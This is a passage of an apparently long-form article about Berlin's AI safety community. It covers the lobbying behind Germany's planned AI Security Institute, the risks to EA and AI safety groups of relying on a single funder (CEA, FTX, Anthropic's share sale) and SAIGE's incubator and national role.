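KIRA, where Fox works, had lobbied for such an institute for more than a year. In March 2025 it sent a three-page paper to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and two other ministries, according to its entry in the German lobbying register, *AI Security Institute* (2025). KIRA asked for an independent scientific institute that would identify AI threats to national security and advise the government, but not regulate. It also recommended that the institute be a state-owned company, be exempt from public-sector pay limits and eventually have access to classified information.

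The government's plan resembles KIRA's on the main point, a scientific body without regulatory powers. But Germany's AI industry association also sent its own paper to members of the Bundestag and several ministries in May 2026 (Lobbyregister, 2026), and a group of researchers had proposed a broad institute in October 2025. Public concern then grew when Germans debated whether criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to attack the financial system. It is hard to say how much any one of these influenced the plan, even though KIRA's paper has a date, a list of recipients and specific demands.

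It would be even harder to credit AI Safety Berlin, a meetup that had been public for only about a month when KIRA sent its paper. The evening with Fox and Negele came after the Council's decision. No public source connects Allgaier or AI Safety Berlin to the creation of DE-AISI, and he doesn't seem to have taken a public position on it. The network may have informed people who later worked on the issue, but this is unconfirmed.

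### Staff and expertise

DE-AISI could matter more to the network as an employer. Germany's digital minister wants world-class experts, and a broad institute would need people who can test models, judge cyber and biological risks, and explain the results to ministries. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, calls recruiting top international talent the absolute priority and asks for €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that. The UK's institute, which many Germans treat as a model, has £66 million a year.

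German rules normally stop federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, so money alone won't solve the problem. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report of a 45% rise in pay for AI safety and alignment specialists since 2023. They suggest making DE-AISI a state-owned limited company like SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which has more freedom over salaries. Parliament would have to grant DE-AISI similar exemptions, because becoming a limited company would not exempt it automatically.

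A Berlin office should make it easier for local people to apply, and some members of the network already have relevant experience. But the nucleus draws on existing staff at the two authorities, so there may be few new jobs at first. An institute that looks for leading international experts may also hire few people who have just finished an introductory course.

Two other groups in the city, SAIGE and the Hertie AI Policy Initiative, took up the subject more directly in *An AI Safety and Prosperity Institute for Germany?*, a public discussion of whether the institute should also study AI's effects on jobs and competitiveness. The speakers were Lucy Czachowski, who heads AI and cloud policy at Bitkom, and Jacob Schaal, who researches AI and the labour market at King's College London. All the places filled up. AI Safety Berlin did not co-host the event, although it had worked with the Hertie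 group on the Europe 2031 evening.

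## Funding, career risk and the case for a national organisation

AI Safety Berlin started without funding, while SAIGE set out to raise enough money for a permanent national organisation. Allgaier's comments on money are relevant to both, because he lived on grants for three years and later saw his old group lose a grant.

### Depending on one funder

Between 2019 and 2022, CEA approved every funding application Allgaier made, for EA Berlin, EA Germany and EAGxBerlin. He later wrote that he was very grateful to CEA and its donors, but sometimes found it hard that EA Germany depended on one foundation, whose constraints might differ from EA Germany's. He thought that Rob Gledhill, who then managed CEA's community-building grants, handled this dilemma very well, but that even a great grantmaker can't replace a mix of funders.

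Allgaier made these remarks while discussing who gets into EA events. He knew of at least one case where he thought an American organiser had rejected someone the average German organiser would probably have accepted. He suggested that German groups cooperate with CEA wherever possible but still make their own admission decisions, especially where Germans and Americans might judge a person differently. That is easier if CEA isn't a group's only funder. He gave no example of CEA using a grant to force an admission decision.

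In 2023 CEA withdrew money it had already committed to EA Berlin. Allgaier no longer worked for the group, so he lost no income. But EA Berlin was hiring a community manager, and the top candidates unexpectedly found that there was no money for the job. The group cancelled the position, at least for the time being.

Allgaier had heard that CEA did this mainly because it gave city groups a lower priority after cases of sexual harassment in the movement became public that February. As far as he knew, none of the cases had happened in Germany. He said there might be other reasons he didn't know about. Money was short at the time. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had gone bankrupt in November 2022, and CEA cited the bankruptcy when it closed a separate grant programme for community events.

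He thought it was fair to give groups less when total funding fell, and he saw strong cases for moving money from general EA groups to groups for a particular cause or career. But he found it hard to justify leaving a city group of EA Berlin's size without even a part-time organiser. He concluded that relying entirely on CEA was riskier than he had thought, and that city and national groups should probably try harder to find other funders.

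This has not become easier since. CEA paused payouts to groups for part of 2025. According to CEA's *Important announcement for groups pause of grant payouts*, organisers who needed basic funding before 1 August had to apply by 23 May. CEA's larger grants, which cover staff, were open only to groups that already had one. In 2026, according to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, EA Funds took over evaluating those larger grants, having become part of CEA the previous summer. City groups could previously apply to EA Funds as a second funder, so the merger leaves them with fewer separate decision-makers.

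Regular grants don't remove the risk for the person in the job, either. A part-time organiser in Barcelona had funding in 2023, 2024 and 2025. EA Barcelona's *The reality of long term EA community building* reports that the group nevertheless decided to return to volunteers for now, partly because of the professional risk.

### What several funders protect against

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year. A group with one funder then has a 20% chance of losing its whole budget. If three funders each pay a third and decide independently, the chance that all three withdraw is 0.2³ = 0.8%, but the chance that at least one withdraws is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. The group loses a fifth of its budget on average in both cases, but with three funders it has more frequent cuts and very rarely loses everything.

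How much this helps depends on what the group spends its money on. If it pays for rooms and food, it can respond to a cut by holding fewer events. If it pays one organiser, two-thirds of a salary may not be enough to keep that person. The group also has to write three applications and three reports, which is a lot of work for one person.

The calculation also assumes that funders withdraw for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that each year there is a 10% chance of a scandal or market crash that makes all three withdraw, and that in other years each withdraws independently with a probability of one in nine. Each funder still has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2), but the chance of losing all three is now about 10.1%.

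| Invented example | One funder | Three independent funders | Three funders with a shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the whole budget | 20% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Chance of losing at least one funder | 20% | 48.8% | 36.8% |
| Average share of the budget lost | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The harassment cases and the FTX bankruptcy affected several funders of EA groups within a few months. Many of these funders also pass on money from the same source, so a group with grants from two organisations could still depend on one donor. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had directed about 55% of the roughly $290 million in known grants for building the EA movement. That included $12 million for the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supported the organiser in Barcelona.

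Allgaier once pointed out that Berlin's EA coworking office was doing well, and that members could probably pay most of the cost of shared offices and flats, which would then not depend on donors. Members' fees can cover a desk or a lunch, but they are unlikely to cover an organiser's salary, and high fees would keep out some of the newcomers a field-building group wants to reach.

Crowdfunding is another way to spread the risk, but many small donors may use the same website. Allgaier was "quite a fan" of Manifund because it made small-scale crowdfunding easier. Later, during a dispute about someone Manifund had hired, he was sad that it had become practically unusable for many EA charities and donors.

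### Career decisions and the Anthropic share sale

In 2026 Allgaier applied the same caution to careers, in a comment on a forum post predicting that the AI company Anthropic would soon sell shares to the public. Anthropic's founders and many of its employees had promised to give away much of their wealth, so the post also predicted far more money for AI safety and urged readers to prepare to distribute it. Allgaier advised being "very cautious" about hard-to-reverse career decisions that depended on the share sale.

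The situation reminded him of the FTX Future Fund, through which FTX's founder and colleagues gave money to AI safety and other causes in 2022. Allgaier recalled, with a question mark, that the fund roughly doubled the money available for AI safety. Many people who had been donating from well-paid jobs left them to start new organisations. A few months later the fund collapsed. Funding returned to its earlier level, but many more people were competing for it, so applicants had to meet a much higher standard than before the boom. He guessed, again with a question mark, that hundreds of people might have made costly decisions that they would regret without the FTX money.

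Allgaier conceded that "Anthropic is not FTX" but didn't say how the difference should change anyone's plans. FTX's founder is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud, and the exchange's money disappeared almost overnight, whereas Anthropic is a working company. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors paid about $93.5 billion in the public offering, according to Anthropic (2026).

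The donations are less certain than the sale. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources. Anthropic has already put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has not announced when the fund will pay anything out. Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, which the company will match with more shares. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, but these pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic's prospectus describes them as voluntary and revocable.

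Most employees and other holders can't sell their shares for up to 180 days, which would be until mid-May 2027. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell some of theirs. Employees can also put their donations into donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement, so the money may take even longer to reach a charity. Someone who resigned in December 2026 to start an AI safety group would need savings or another grant in the meantime.

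All these gifts also depend on one share price. The news site TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were worth about $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. Four days later, Canelakes used the same method and got about $144 billion. Anthropic could therefore create thousands of new donors who all have less to give at the same time, much like the three funders with a shared shock. A fall in the price would usually shrink the donations rather than wipe them out, which is an improvement on FTX.

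It is also unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety, let alone to meetups in Germany. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for the same money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs one of them, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, written before the sale, also compares the expected money with 2022, but focuses more on how sudden wealth changed the atmosphere in the movement.

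Waiting also has a downside, because good projects will be delayed if nobody trains to evaluate grants until the money arrives. According to the post Allgaier was answering, only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. He warned only against steps that are hard to undo, so someone following his advice can still evaluate grants part-time, take unpaid leave, or get a signed grant before resigning. ENAIS gave similar advice when it launched in 2023 and was looking for permanent staff. It expected to need several months to find the money and told applicants "don't quit your job yet!"

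### Starting a project without waiting

Allgaier doesn't want people to wait for a grant before they do anything. He advises them to start the projects they would like to see, but to run a small test first and get honest feedback. This fits his caution about careers, because a trial meetup takes one evening and the organiser learns whether anybody comes.

His main worry was that people who were new to community-building, or had received little feedback, might overlook ways in which a public project could harm other organisations that use the EA name. He wanted them to check with someone experienced first, though he also told people not to overestimate the risk. If he was right about why EA Berlin lost its grant, the loss illustrates the problem, because the group had no known cases of its own and lost the money over events elsewhere in the movement.

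Allgaier doesn't think volunteers can do everything. When he criticised int/a for moving slowly, he thought its lack of paid staff was probably part of the reason, and said he would be excited to see what it could do with funding.

### What SAIGE offers

SAIGE is a more ambitious example of starting first and raising money later. Jessica Pu Wang paid for it herself at first and was its only full-time worker for the first six months, with help from volunteers and advisers. Allgaier doesn't seem to have commented on it publicly.

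Wang's case for Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) begins with Germany's supply of technical graduates. On its funding page, SAIGE cites official figures showing that 35% of master's degrees in Germany are in STEM subjects, compared with an EU average of 25%. It also counts about 300,000 students a year in these subjects and more than 110,000 in law. But it argues that "virtually none" of the best go into AGI safety work, and that they take traditional jobs, for example in mechanical engineering, because they lack the context and contacts to do anything else.

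The figures show that Germany has many people with relevant degrees, but not how many already work in AI safety, how many would like to, or whether there are enough jobs for them. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, an AI safety researcher who applied to mentor for SAIGE, says that some people in Germany move abroad to work in the field, while others take up different work because they want to stay or never hear that AI safety is an option. A German programme could make a difference for those who stay.

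The main programme of Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) is its incubator, a part-time online course and research project. According to *Incubator (Spring 2026)*, participants take an intensive two-week course, then work on a project with a mentor from April to July, for about eight hours a week. For this first round, SAIGE received 69 applications from prospective mentors and accepted 22, saying it didn't have the capacity for more. The number of applications is a good sign for the supply of mentors, but it doesn't measure how many Germans want to enter the field, and mentors can work from other countries.

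SAIGE also runs a "Pivot Track" for mid-career professionals, which had 43 applications by late February. SAIGE reported nearly 300 registrations for its online launch. Application and registration counts usually overstate participation. In the winter 2023 round of the AI Safety Collab course, for example, 118 people applied and 63 attended at least one session.

SAIGE's later work has been larger and more often in person. It listed 85 people at its first in-person event, a talk in Berlin in April 2026. It then planned a Europe-wide conference with the Foresight Institute for about 230 people, with a showcase of incubator projects and a panel on government AI security institutes. Safe AI Germany's *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day* names BlueDot Impact and the Global Technology Risk Foundation as supporters. By autumn SAIGE had a second full-time worker. Foresight Institute's *Fellowship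 for Safe AI Germany* mentions plans for a residential programme in Berlin.

There are no public figures on how many incubator participants have since found work in AI safety. The first round ended only in July, so it is early to expect many to have done so. SAIGE's definition of success includes permanent jobs, short contracts, fellowships, new organisations, and unpaid work such as advising policymakers or giving an educational talk. A total that combined career changes with single talks would be a poor measure of SAIGE's effect.

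Wang lists ways SAIGE could fail. The first is that she burns out and the project stalls, which she wants to prevent by paying more staff. Another is that participants aren't quite good enough for the leading AI safety organisations and return to ordinary technology jobs, in which case the counterfactual impact would be close to zero, according to the funding page. SAIGE's answer is to select participants more strictly. But the strongest applicants are the most likely to find a way into the field without SAIGE, so strict selection could raise the number of successes while lowering the share that SAIGE caused.

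She also worries about how Germans will understand the term "AI safety". They often associate *Sicherheit*, which means both safety and security, with industrial standards or data protection, so engineers might expect dull compliance work. SAIGE plans to describe the problems in terms German engineers already respect, such as reliability and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), and then introduce the risks of advanced AI.

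Funding is another weakness. Manifund lists 20 donations to SAIGE totalling about $89,300, of which $80,000, or about 90%, came from a single donor. SAIGE has more funders than EA Berlin had in 2023, but losing the largest one would have nearly the same effect, at least on this platform. The conference also received its $30,000 on Manifund in a single donation.

### Local groups and a national organisation

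Several local organisers want a national body to do what their own groups can't. Jonathan Mannhart, who runs a local group, wrote on SAIGE's funding page that there is often a gap between attending a reading group and meeting the people who can help someone change career. He added that university groups don't appeal to everyone. Martin Milbradt, a community builder in Berlin, thought a German AI safety day would be hard to hold without an organisation behind it, and wanted more material in German. These commenters were supporting a fundraiser, and some knew Wang, so their comments are weak evidence of what organisers in general think.

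Still, the practical argument for a national organisation is good. A small town may have two people interested in AI safety and no mentor. An online incubator can connect them with a researcher in another city, while a local group there might never get started. A national organisation can also register a legal association, pay for software and write guides once, so that each group doesn't have to. SAIGE has been helping people set up groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg, so national coordination can increase local activity.

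Local groups are better at repeated contact because people who live nearby can meet after work every few weeks, and organisers get to know them well enough to make useful introductions. A volunteer can also find out whether a local group works by giving up a few evenings for meetups, whereas a national organisation may already have hired staff by the time it finds out. In Berlin, at least, the local network can draw a crowd without national help. AI Safety Berlin's Europe 2031 evening drew more than twice as many people as SAIGE's first session in the city, although the two events had different subjects and speakers.

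If all the local groups rely on SAIGE for mentors, software and money, the burnout of one director or the loss of one donor could affect all of them, whereas Aachen's organisers can carry on if Berlin's lose interest. It therefore makes sense for SAIGE to provide mentors, career programmes and large conferences, and for local groups to keep their own contacts and enough independence to continue without it.

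### Separating AI safety from EA

AI Safety Berlin and SAIGE present themselves as AI safety organisations rather than EA groups. This makes it easier to invite an engineer or civil servant who cares about AI but has no interest in EA's other causes. It can also help EA groups, because members better suited to work on animal welfare or global health may leave if meetings are mostly about AI.

The main drawback of separation is duplication, because two communities in one city need two sets of organisers, events and grants, even when many of the same people attend both. A newcomer who arrives through AI safety may also never hear the wider arguments about how to choose a cause. Allgaier said there were strong cases for funding cause groups over general ones, which is compatible with separation, but he was talking about budgets and doesn't seem to have argued for splitting the communities.

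The separation is only partial. SAIGE's advisers include the directors of EA UK and EA Switzerland, and the listing for its incubator includes more engagement with EA among the benefits. A separate name might have protected a group from the 2023 decision about EA city groups. It would have offered less protection from the FTX collapse, because AI safety projects and EA groups had relied on many of the same donors.
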